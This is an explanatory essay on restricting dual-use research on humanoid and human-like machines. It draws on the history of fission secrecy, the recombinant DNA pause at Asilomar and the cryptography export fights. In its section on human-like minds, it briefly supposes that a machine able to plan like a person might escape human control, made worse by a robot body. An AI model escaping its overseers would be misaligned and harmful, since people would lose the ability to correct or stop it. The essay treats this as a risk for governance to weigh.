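# Whether and how to restrict dual-use research on human-like machines

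## What counts as dual-use research on human-like machines, and where it can be restricted

Dual-use research is done for a beneficial purpose, but someone can also use its results to cause serious harm. Human-like machines are machines that resemble people in body and movement, in voice, face and conversation, or in mind. Scientists and governments have argued since 1939 about holding back dangerous research, first in nuclear physics, later in genetics, cryptography and virology, and now in robotics and AI. They argue about whether to restrict the work at all and about where to step in, because there are many steps between a first idea and an eventual injury.

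Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, trained a controller to keep a humanoid robot on its feet, using a physics simulator rather than a real robot. The controller consists of two learned programs, one for the legs and one for the arms, which were trained together while increasingly strong simulated forces pulled at the robot's hands. It ran on two different makes of humanoid, which carried loads, pulled a cart and opened doors. The team put the code online.

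A care home could use all of that. Helping a person up from a chair is already a benchmark task for humanoids, according to *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a review of robots that work in physical contact with people. A robot can't do this task if it topples when someone pulls on its hands.

Armies could use this research too. Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco company with a $24 million Pentagon contract, uses data from warehouses and shipyards to train humanoids for war zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, talks of sending robots into a building instead of bombing it, and Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) reports his estimate that humanoids could be used in war in 2027. Pathak has a commercial interest in that estimate. Foundation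 has deployed about ten robots, the ones in Ukraine moved objects around, and outside experts think large-scale use in war is many years off. Still, the civilian and military uses draw on the same skill. In Zhang and colleagues' carrying tests, the controller compensated for loads of up to 20 newtons, the weight of about two kilograms, which is enough to cover a dinner tray or a handgun.

### Body, conversation and mind

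A walking controller makes a machine physically more like a person, and the main harms people fear from that are violence and surveillance. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, describes hijackers who take over household robots to threaten or assault the people who live with them, and drones that follow a target from home to work. Many of the harms it lists don't require a human shape, and cars and drones do most of the damage in its worst scenarios. Legs and hands add access to stairwells, closed rooms and any tool with a handle.

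A machine can also be human-like in how it communicates, even if it has no body. At a nursing home in Shenzhen, a small robot called Wukong listens to residents' stories, then summarizes their feelings and offers a few words of comfort, according to *How large is China's companion robot market?* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The residents seem to like it. Someone who can build that can also build a machine that wins a lonely person's trust in order to rob them. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) attribute a particular risk of impersonation and of exploiting individuals to the way such models mimic human speech and appearance. Software can manipulate thousands of people in these ways at once.

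Machines with human-like minds raise the fear that they could harm people or be harmed by them. A machine that plans and acts as well as a person might escape human control, and Vermeer and colleagues argue that a robot body would make the consequences worse because the machine could act directly on the physical world. A machine that feels might suffer at human hands, though whether any machine can feel is an open question. Such suffering would not fit the usual idea of dual use well, because it could happen in the laboratory, to the machine being studied, without anyone intending harm. Keeping the paper secret would limit how many copies other people made but would not help that machine.

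### Two meanings of "dual use"

Export officials and biologists mean different things by "dual use". In European Union law, as summarised in EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, dual-use items are goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Biologists mostly mean a conflict between benefit and harm. Grinbaum and Adomaitis take their definition from a 2004 US National Research Council report, which covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge or products that others could divert to threaten public health, the environment or national security. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, points to analysts who also include accidents.

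The distinction between military and civilian use differs from the distinction between harm and benefit. Many people would approve of a robot that hauls supplies for soldiers under attack, although its use is military. Emptying a pensioner's bank account with a cloned voice is a civilian use that does serious harm. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, also hold that military use is not automatically misuse, and they choose the broad meaning of dual-use research for robotics, which weighs benefit against harm. "Dual-use research" has that meaning from here on.

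An obvious objection to the term "dual-use" is that it covers everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that kitchen knives are used in at least half of knife crimes, yet nobody blames the knife maker. They therefore require a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, whether through malice or negligence. This test works well enough to exclude knives and include anthrax. With human-like machines, the scale of potential harm is harder to judge from the research itself. One robot attacking one person does roughly as much harm as a knife, while a flaw that lets a stranger command every robot of that model could cause harm on a large scale, and the same controller may be used in both cases.

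### The path from idea to harm

A researcher's idea can lead to someone's injury through a series of stages: an experiment or simulation, a paper, the code and model weights, the hardware, and finally the use. Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI system work, and anyone who has them can run and alter the system. Each control acts at some point along this path.

Furthest upstream are research controls, rules about which research people may do, fund or continue. A moratorium is an agreed or imposed halt to a line of research, for a set time or until certain conditions hold. A funding condition is milder: the work remains legal, but the funder will not pay for it, or will pay only if the laboratory takes precautions. These are the only controls that can keep the knowledge from existing at all. They grip best where experiments are expensive, and a good deal of robotics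 no longer is. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, taught a humanoid to lift a medical mannequin out of bed and into a wheelchair. Training to a competitive standard took about an hour, in simulation, on one consumer graphics card. A funding condition means little to someone who can do that at home. (The robot is another matter, which is one reason to look hard at the hardware stage.)

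From the paper stage onwards, publication controls govern what people may make public from completed research, when, and to whom. In prepublication review, someone assesses possible misuse before a paper, code or data set comes out. This may lead to redaction, where the researchers publish the finding but leave out details that would help an attacker.

Code and weights allow finer choices, and Righetti and Boulanin urge roboticists to treat openness as a continuum. Under staged release, developers publish weaker versions or single components first and stronger ones later, while watching for misuse. Under gated access, only users who identify themselves and accept conditions get the files. Licence terms forbid certain uses, as when Boston Dynamics prohibits buyers from arming its general-purpose robots. Unlike gating, a licence restrains people after they have the files, through the threat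 of a lawsuit or of lost updates, so it works only on people whom the owner can find and who want to avoid those penalties.

Export control, which legally requires a licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreigners, covers several stages. The EU's definition of an exporter includes researchers and covers electronic transmission, so a scientist who emails a controlled file abroad may be exporting it. The ordinary law on assault and fraud already applies at the last stage, use.

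Restricting research and restricting publication are different decisions, and a government can make one without the other. They are easily confused, and Righetti and Boulanin put pausing the work and not publishing it under one heading, as two ways to avoid a risk. The policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. It is much less strict about publication, suggesting only that editors who receive manuscripts from the neighbouring category of "potential" cases "could consider" a stricter review. A defence ministry might well do the reverse, funding the work and keeping the results secret. A successful research control prevents anyone from gaining the knowledge, whereas a successful publication control leaves it with a few people, so it matters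 a great deal who they are.

### Why restrict, and why not

The clearest reason to restrict release is that it can't be undone once strangers have copied a file, whereas a funder can later lift a pause. Misuse also takes few resources in robotics. Righetti and Boulanin judge that any motivated person or group could assemble a mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought parts, while nuclear weapons take the resources of a state. In their example closest to the walking controller, Ukrainian manufacturers build kamikaze drones around Betaflight, an open flight-control program. This is good evidence that civilian control software ends up in weapons, but weaker evidence of harm, since many people would count Ukraine's defence among the benefits. Their other example, the Islamic State's use of commercial drones and open software in its attacks, is clearer evidence of harm.

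The first argument against restriction is the freedom of research, which the German and Austrian constitutions protect and which Grinbaum and Adomaitis call a permanent counterweight to calculations of risk. Since no country lets scientists run every experiment they like, this freedom is better read as requiring those who want a restriction to justify it than as ruling restrictions out. A more practical argument is that restriction can make results harder to reproduce. In *Booster Gym*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) released a complete code framework for humanoid walking because many small implementation details affect whether a gait that works in simulation keeps a real robot upright. Another laboratory with only the paper would struggle to check such a result or build on it.

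Secrecy can also leave defenders worse equipped than attackers. Defenders need cloned voices to practise detecting them, and they need to read the code of household robots to protect the robots from hijackers.

The last objection is that restrictions may favour powerful organisations. Large firms and ministries can afford lawyers and review boards, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis warn that unknown teams may be unable to comply. Righetti and Boulanin favour some screening of high-risk work, but worry that companies or governments would use it as a pretext to close off their own research. The objection is strongest against publication controls, which leave the knowledge with whoever produced it. It does not apply to a moratorium that binds everyone, though one that binds only universities would make the problem worse.

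Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that a robot with a good controller could carry a weapon. The disagreement is about how much difference withholding the controller would make and what would be lost by doing so, and both questions can be examined case by case.

### Five tests

Wang and colleagues posted their framework about a month after Zhang and colleagues posted theirs, and it runs on one of the same two robots. Taking down either repository would have left the other, so others could still have learned how to make the robots walk. Coping with strong pulls on the hands was newer, and a restriction there might have delayed others. Robert Rosner observes in his preface to the volume Harris edited that what is high precision today is run-of-the-mill tomorrow, so a delay is usually the most a restriction can achieve.

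Righetti and Boulanin say that how ready a piece of work is for misuse depends on its maturity and the form of its release. Misusing a theoretical paper would take a lot of further work, but misusing a tested and documented software package would take very little. By that measure *Booster Gym* is very ready, since it comes with a trained walking policy and tools to load it onto the robot. Righetti and Boulanin also show a standard risk matrix, in which users score likelihood and severity from one to three and multiply the two scores. The matrix is useful for prompting discussion but a poor basis for a decision, because a near-certain nuisance and an improbable massacre both score three.

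How useful the research is to defenders varies more than the general argument for openness suggests. Developers can train detectors against a voice cloner, but a walking controller gives a defender little beyond some idea of how the machine recovers from a push.

Rosner points out that governance presumes the ability to identify and punish violators, and that tracing an attack to its source, already hard in biology, may be practically impossible with information technology. Funding conditions are the usual substitute for policing. But Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that the developers of large AI models rely mostly on private capital, so grant conditions don't reach them, and that a rule in one country does not necessarily prevent misuse in another. Even the American biology policy only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funds to follow it, and it exempts purely computational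 research unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The same exemption in robotics would cover most of the work on walking controllers.

Vermeer and colleagues take the dangers seriously, but they expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they find few if any broad restrictions on robots' capabilities that would not endanger economic competitiveness. Restrictions can also harm people who have no say in them, including patients and care workers. Moving a patient from bed to chair is among the most physically hazardous jobs in care, and the patient has to wait until somebody is free to do it. Miller and colleagues are far from solving this problem, since their robot can lift only about 35 kilograms and their mannequin weighed 15. But a general halt to research on humanoid control in 2025, when Zhang and colleagues posted their code, would have stopped Miller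 and colleagues' work as well.

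## Scientists restrain themselves: nuclear fission and recombinant DNA, 1939 to 1976

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, began to worry about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium could split. In such a reaction, each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split more nuclei. Szilard thought chain reactions might bring an industrial revolution, and perhaps a disaster first. In 1935 he proposed that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Britain's leading physicists were unused to the idea of scientific secrecy and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the form he then had in mind.

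### Fission, 1939 to 1940

Szilard was in New York when news of fission arrived in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, whereas Szilard wanted to assume it would work and take precautions. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

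Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. Days after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, Fermi gave in and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled a full plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but editors would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan, as did Niels Bohr and a group in Washington.

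Joliot refused within about a week. His group disliked secrecy, doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact apparently proposed by two refugees, and feared losing the money for nuclear power research if others published first. An American press release had also persuaded them, wrongly, that the secret was already out. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

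Withholding worked much better from 1940. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American editors to send him possibly sensitive papers on fission before printing them. He circulated each one to a small group of physicists and told the editor what they had decided. He expected the journals to publish withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that authors would keep their credit. By June 1941, 237 journals were cooperating with the wider scheme, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American account, calls the arrangement very successful, but adds that physicists were soon submitting almost no papers because most had gone into war work. The war had also changed minds. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

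One important paper appeared before the system was fully in place. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists reported making element 93, now called neptunium. Louis Turner at Princeton had just agreed to withhold a paper predicting that this route would lead to a new element that could fission, which we call plutonium. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) found that German scientists read the Berkeley paper and learned from it that neptunium turns into a long-lived element 94. The censors had been right to worry about this paper, but it did Germany little good. German physicists lacked the accelerators to make samples of the new element, and in Popp and colleagues' view Germany never started a bomb programme.

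### Did the graphite secret matter?

People who argue that the secrecy worked often cite the case of graphite. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi measured very low absorption in carbon, and his Columbia colleague George Pegram asked him to keep the figure secret. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured a much higher absorption in graphite, and the Germans concentrated on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, also attributes Germany's decision to abandon graphite to an error by Bothe.

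Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and redid the calculations. Physicists express neutron absorption as an area per atom, here in millibarns. Fermi measured 3.0 for pure carbon, close to the modern value of about 3.2, but Park and colleagues attribute the closeness to flaws in his experiment, and an American repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Bothe got 9.2 for the best German graphite. He calculated this from how far neutrons travelled through it, using a figure for carbon's scattering about a fifth too low (the Americans used nearly the same one). Correcting that figure lowers his result to 7.7, just below the 7.8 limit above which a German colleague had calculated that no chain reaction could work. The purest graphite in Fermi's first working reactor had a value of 4.1. Most of the gap between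 7.7 and 4.1 was real, because the German graphite contained several times as much boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly.

Fermi's figure would have given the Germans a reason to look for impurities. Wilhelm Hanle found the boron anyway in April 1941, and the German army's review of February 1942 considered his finding but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. The Americans got theirs from an exceptionally pure petroleum coke, which a Pennsylvania oil company produced with the highest wartime priority. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had ended in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of every kind of coke. Popp and colleagues also defend Bothe's measurement and the choice of heavy water.

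So the secret probably made little difference in Germany. It may have hindered Britain more, since Weart reports that British reactor physicists also thought carbon was an unlikely choice.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

The fission physicists continued their experiments but withheld the papers. In 1974 a group of biologists proposed stopping certain experiments with recombinant DNA without restricting publication. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, and can then put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Scientists at a 1973 conference had asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg took up the question.

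In a letter to the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already have, or new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass on) or to other DNA that copies itself.

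They were worried partly because the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, commonly lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. They asked scientists to weigh carefully any plans to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but not to stop such work. They admitted that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risks, and that some worthwhile research would suffer. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

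Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause was voluntary and had no inspectors, so that claim can only cover experiments that other scientists would have heard about.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. It drew 134 scientists according to Time's *Doomsday*, or 150 according to the National Library of Medicine. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk.

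| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes, with no sign of added danger | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that sprays droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria |
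| High | Extending drug resistance in a highly virulent human pathogen | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air |

The weakened bacteria were an important part of the agreement. Biologists at the meeting realised that they could develop strains barely able to survive outside a laboratory, and plasmids unable to move to other hosts. Berg and colleagues expected these to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, provided that researchers tested them rigorously first. A few experiments remained off limits, including cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The scheme was provisional, and its designers wanted protection to be strictest at the start and to change as they learned more.

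In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines on this model for the research it funded. They prescribed four levels of physical containment, set requirements for weakened hosts, and prohibited some experiments. A laboratory that ignored them risked losing its grants. From 1978 the NIH loosened the rules in stages, as the feared infections did not appear, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments. The Asilomar statement also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories around the world still use, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

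### Why the pause held

Few laboratories could do this work in 1974. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique, signed the letter, so they were giving up experiments of their own when they asked others to stop. Joliot, by contrast, had heard the plan from two refugees on the edge of a rival group, and Weart thinks he might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr.

Funding also mattered, because American biologists largely depended on the NIH, which could later attach the rules to its grants, and few private companies worked in the field, as Inf'OGM (2025), a French publication critical of genetically modified organisms, points out. Scientists also gave up little by complying. The pause covered two types of experiment and lasted about seven months, with a meeting planned from the start, while the 1939 plan would have withheld papers "until further notice".

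Finally, the scientists at Asilomar gave regulators commitments they could use. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) uses the theory of speech acts to explain how the participants bound themselves to conditions on their own work, which the NIH could then convert into policy.

Two attempts at secrecy and one pause are too few cases to show which of these conditions are necessary. Breit's scheme had no end date and covered many researchers, but their papers all had to pass through journals, whose editors cooperated, and the war gave everyone a reason to comply.

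### Deliberate misuse and the public

Containment protects people from accidents, and the organisers in 1975 left biological weapons off the agenda. Many people then thought the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had largely settled the matter, according to Rice University. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty but secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years afterwards.

In a 1975 remark that Inf'OGM quotes, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained that the participants had not explicitly considered wider social and ethical implications, including the eventual genetic engineering of humans. Others objected that scientists were discussing public safety without the public. The organisers invited lawyers and eventually admitted some journalists, but that hardly answers the objection.

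Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a say in recombinant DNA research at Harvard. In 1976 their city council held hearings on the work and halted the riskier experiments for some months while a panel of citizens studied them. The panel then let the work go ahead with extra safeguards. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* presents the hearing as an influence on the modern biotechnology industry.

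For the fiftieth anniversary, 300 people from six continents gathered at Asilomar in February 2025, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. This time the agenda included weapons, and one of the resulting statements condemns their development, stockpiling and use. Artists and policymakers attended alongside researchers. That didn't satisfy the signatories of an open statement reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), who challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy and opposed self-regulation by scientists. (GMWatch campaigns against genetically modified crops.)

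The 2025 participants published 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only 10% of them. Making Science Public points out that an entreaty urges someone to act without binding its signatories, so it contains no commitment for a regulator to adopt. The meeting's breadth may have made commitments harder to reach. Specialists discussing one technique could agree on containment levels in 1975, but it is hard to imagine 300 people with such different concerns doing the same for all of biotechnology.

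### Robotics and AI

Robotics lacks most of the conditions of 1974. Many groups work in the field and the tools are cheap, as with Miller and colleagues' patient-lifting robot. No funder has as much influence over AI companies as the NIH had over biologists. The companies also face Joliot's problem, because a company that withholds its work while its rivals release theirs may lose the money for its next project. A scheme like Breit's would miss a lot, because researchers can post papers and code without going through an editor.

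The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left out those of known human viral pathogens as a precaution. Within a month of publication, Rice University reports, a user had put the pathogen data back in and posted the model on the code-sharing site GitHub. Participants discussed the case in 2025. Some proposed data access levels for AI, modelled on biosafety levels, but conceded that these would not be enough by themselves.

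Scientists can also match containment to risk in some experiments on machines. A laboratory can fence off a powerful robot or test an AI agent on isolated computers, and tighten the precautions as the estimated danger rises. But these precautions don't help with software for controlling a robot's walk if it becomes dangerous only when a stranger downloads it.

A voluntary pause is more plausible where few groups can do the work. Virologists paused their most disputed bird-flu experiments in 2012, and the proposed moratorium on artificial consciousness would at least cover a smaller field than robotics. Only a handful of companies can afford to train the largest AI models, so few would have to agree to a pause on those. But these companies compete much harder for money than Berg's colleagues did, and they have no common funder to turn their promises into rules.

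## Cryptography: secrecy orders, voluntary review and the fight over source code, 1975 to 2000

The physicists of 1940 and the biologists of 1974 chose to restrict their own work. Cryptographers, who design and break codes, mostly wanted to publish, and the pressure to hold back came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign governments' messages and protects America's own. Until the 1970s, the country's most advanced cryptographic work was largely confined to the NSA, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

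In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people had to share a secret key before they could write to each other in code. Diffie and Hellman proposed using two different keys. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, compares this to a mailbox lock with two combinations. The owner tells everyone the combination for putting messages in and keeps secret the one for taking them out. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon found a practical version, called RSA. The owner picks two large prime numbers and publishes their product. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but reading it requires the primes, and nobody knows a practical way to use an ordinary computer to recover them from a large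 enough product.

Diffie and Hellman's technique now let strangers exchange secrets without a government's couriers to carry the keys. The NSA had regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets*.

The NSA worried mainly that foreign governments might read the new papers, notice that their own codes were weak and switch to better ones, and that academics might stumble on principles used in American code machines, which would help an enemy attack them. One paper could shorten the life of a lot of hardware, because the machines stayed in use for decades. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030, and that some machines still in use dated from soon after the Second World War.

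The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, told the House committee that the country had already lost vital information through publication, but that he could not describe the cases in public, so outsiders could not check how serious the losses were. He also said that the government had examined every idea the academics had published so far, usually years earlier. His staff worried more about what the same people might find in the next ten years. Wallerstein points out that too much secrecy could itself harm national security, because businesses were moving more of their data over wires and needed good codes to stop fraud and sabotage.

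### A letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium that would include more of them. He warned that articles on encryption fell under the arms-export regulations, and that the authors and the institute might face prosecution. Meyer gave only his home address, and a Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

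The symposium went ahead at Cornell University on 10 October, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them if there was legal trouble, but the government took no action.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent Office must order an inventor to keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency thinks that disclosing it would harm national security. In the 1970s, inventors who disobeyed faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. On 21 April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received such an order for a cipher device he had invented. The order gave no reason, end date or method of appeal.

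Davida told the House committee that he first heard of the order by telephone, while several students waited within earshot. He had already put some of the material into a grant proposal, and his department might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked. Yet the order required him to name the people who had received it.

That same month Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors received a secrecy order covering a cheap voice scrambler. Reason's *Data Privacy* describes it as a device for citizens' band and marine radio that could be adapted to telephones. Newspapers covered both cases, and the Patent Office withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Inman called Davida's order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already been published. He had approved Nicolai's himself when his reviewers disagreed, preferring to err on the side of national security. Afterward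 he required a board of senior staff to agree to any new order.

Orders against independent inventors were rare. In fiscal year 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 of them to defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications that already carried classification markings when they arrived, so 43 covered unmarked applications. By 1980 the NSA had seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

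The law had an obvious gap as a control on research, because it applied only to people who sought a patent. Inman said there would have been no question of an order if Davida had published in an academic journal. An inventor who feared an order therefore had a reason to publish first, the opposite of what the agency wanted. The promised compensation was unlikely to change anyone's mind. The House committee counted 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand secrecy orders, and called the right to compensation more illusory than real.

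### The grants

The NSA also tried to gain influence through research money. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian funder of basic research, sent the NSA cryptography proposals for comment but kept the final decision on funding. In August 1980 an NSF official told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, that the foundation would not fund parts of his latest proposal. The NSA wanted to fund those parts. Adleman said he would not take the money, because he did not know what would happen if the agency wanted to classify his results and he refused.

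After a decision at White House level, both agencies continued to fund cryptography. The NSF approved Adleman's grant that December, with a new condition: he had to let the foundation review any result that might need classification, and to delay publication for up to sixty days while it did so. MIT objected to this wording in the case of his colleague Ronald Rivest and negotiated another version. (It was already sending its cryptography results to the NSA whenever it sent them to outside experts.)

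In biology, the National Institutes of Health had turned the scientists' own commitments into grant conditions. Cryptographers had made no such commitments, and the NSA had to work through a funder that did not think it was its job to control them.

### Voluntary review

Inman wanted powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. He settled for talks, and in 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, made up of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer.

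The group had no security clearance, so it agreed to assume provisionally that publication could endanger the country. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers had advised the president's science adviser that using the arms-export rules to restrain privately developed cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. The House committee found that by mid-September 1980 nobody had given the group's public members a copy of that advice.

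The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it felt unable to judge the need for secrecy. In 1981 it proposed that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part, and neither authors nor journals had to do what the NSA asked. Davida, a member of the group, cast the only dissent. He argued that basic research in this field could not be separated from working systems and that a voluntary scheme might be the first step to a compulsory one.

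By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found two of them sensitive, and it settled both cases with the authors. By 1984 the total was about 200, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*. The NSA had challenged nine, of which authors changed six and withdrew three. Wallerstein estimated that the whole field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so the NSA was probably reviewing a large share of them. In 1996 the National Research Council found that the scheme was still running, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term chilling effect.

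It is much harder to tell whether the scheme protected any secrets. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would be published before the agency's reviewers could react, and an author with such a paper was free to ignore them. Researchers may have cooperated mainly because the NSA asked for so little.

Wallerstein also thought cryptography was an unusually easy case. It had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and the reviewing agency was expert in the subject and used it every day. Humanoid robotics has many more authors, and no agency knows the field as well as the NSA knew cryptography, so anyone reviewing walking controllers would first have to work out what makes one dangerous.

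### A book could leave the country, a disk could not

The government controlled software more tightly than papers. The State Department kept encryption on the Munitions List, the list of military goods that need an export licence, and in 1996 most products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on it. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key, the length in the government's 1977 standard for civilian use, has 65,536 times as many.

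The export rules applied even to Americans who simply travelled abroad with encryption programs on their laptops. One of those programs was PGP, which Phil Zimmermann had released free of charge in 1991. The State Department did not create a personal-use exemption for these travellers until February 1996, according to EFF's *ITAR, AER, and Encryption Export Archive*. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, campaigns for digital rights and backed one of the lawsuits described below.

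Published information was exempt from export controls. In 1994 an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with pages of source code, the human-readable form of a program. Officials replied that the book could be exported freely. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and they ruled that the disk was a munition.

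Source code in a book differs from the same code on a disk only in the labour of typing or scanning it, though that was some reason to treat them differently. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed volumes of PGP's source code, which had left the United States legally, and rebuilt the program. By then the Clinton administration had moved control of most commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose rules kept the distinction between printed and electronic code.

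### Bernstein and Junger

Two academics challenged the controls under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper. The State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence, and he sued in 1995. In 1996 a federal district court in California held that source code is speech. Later that year it held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. It reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules in 1997.

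The government argued that it was regulating what the software did when it ran, not the ideas in it. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected this argument by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the code does not lose its protection because a computer can also run it. The majority also found that the licensing system lacked the safeguards the Constitution requires. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, some applications could wait indefinitely, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

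The Ninth Circuit withdrew this ruling in September 1999 to rehear the case before a larger panel, though people often cite it as settled law. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the district court, which dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat of enforcement.

Peter Junger taught computer law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for the programs in electronic form. A district court ruled for the government in 1998, finding that encryption code is mainly functional rather than expressive. On 4 April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges compared code to a musical score,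 which most people can't read but which communicates to musicians.

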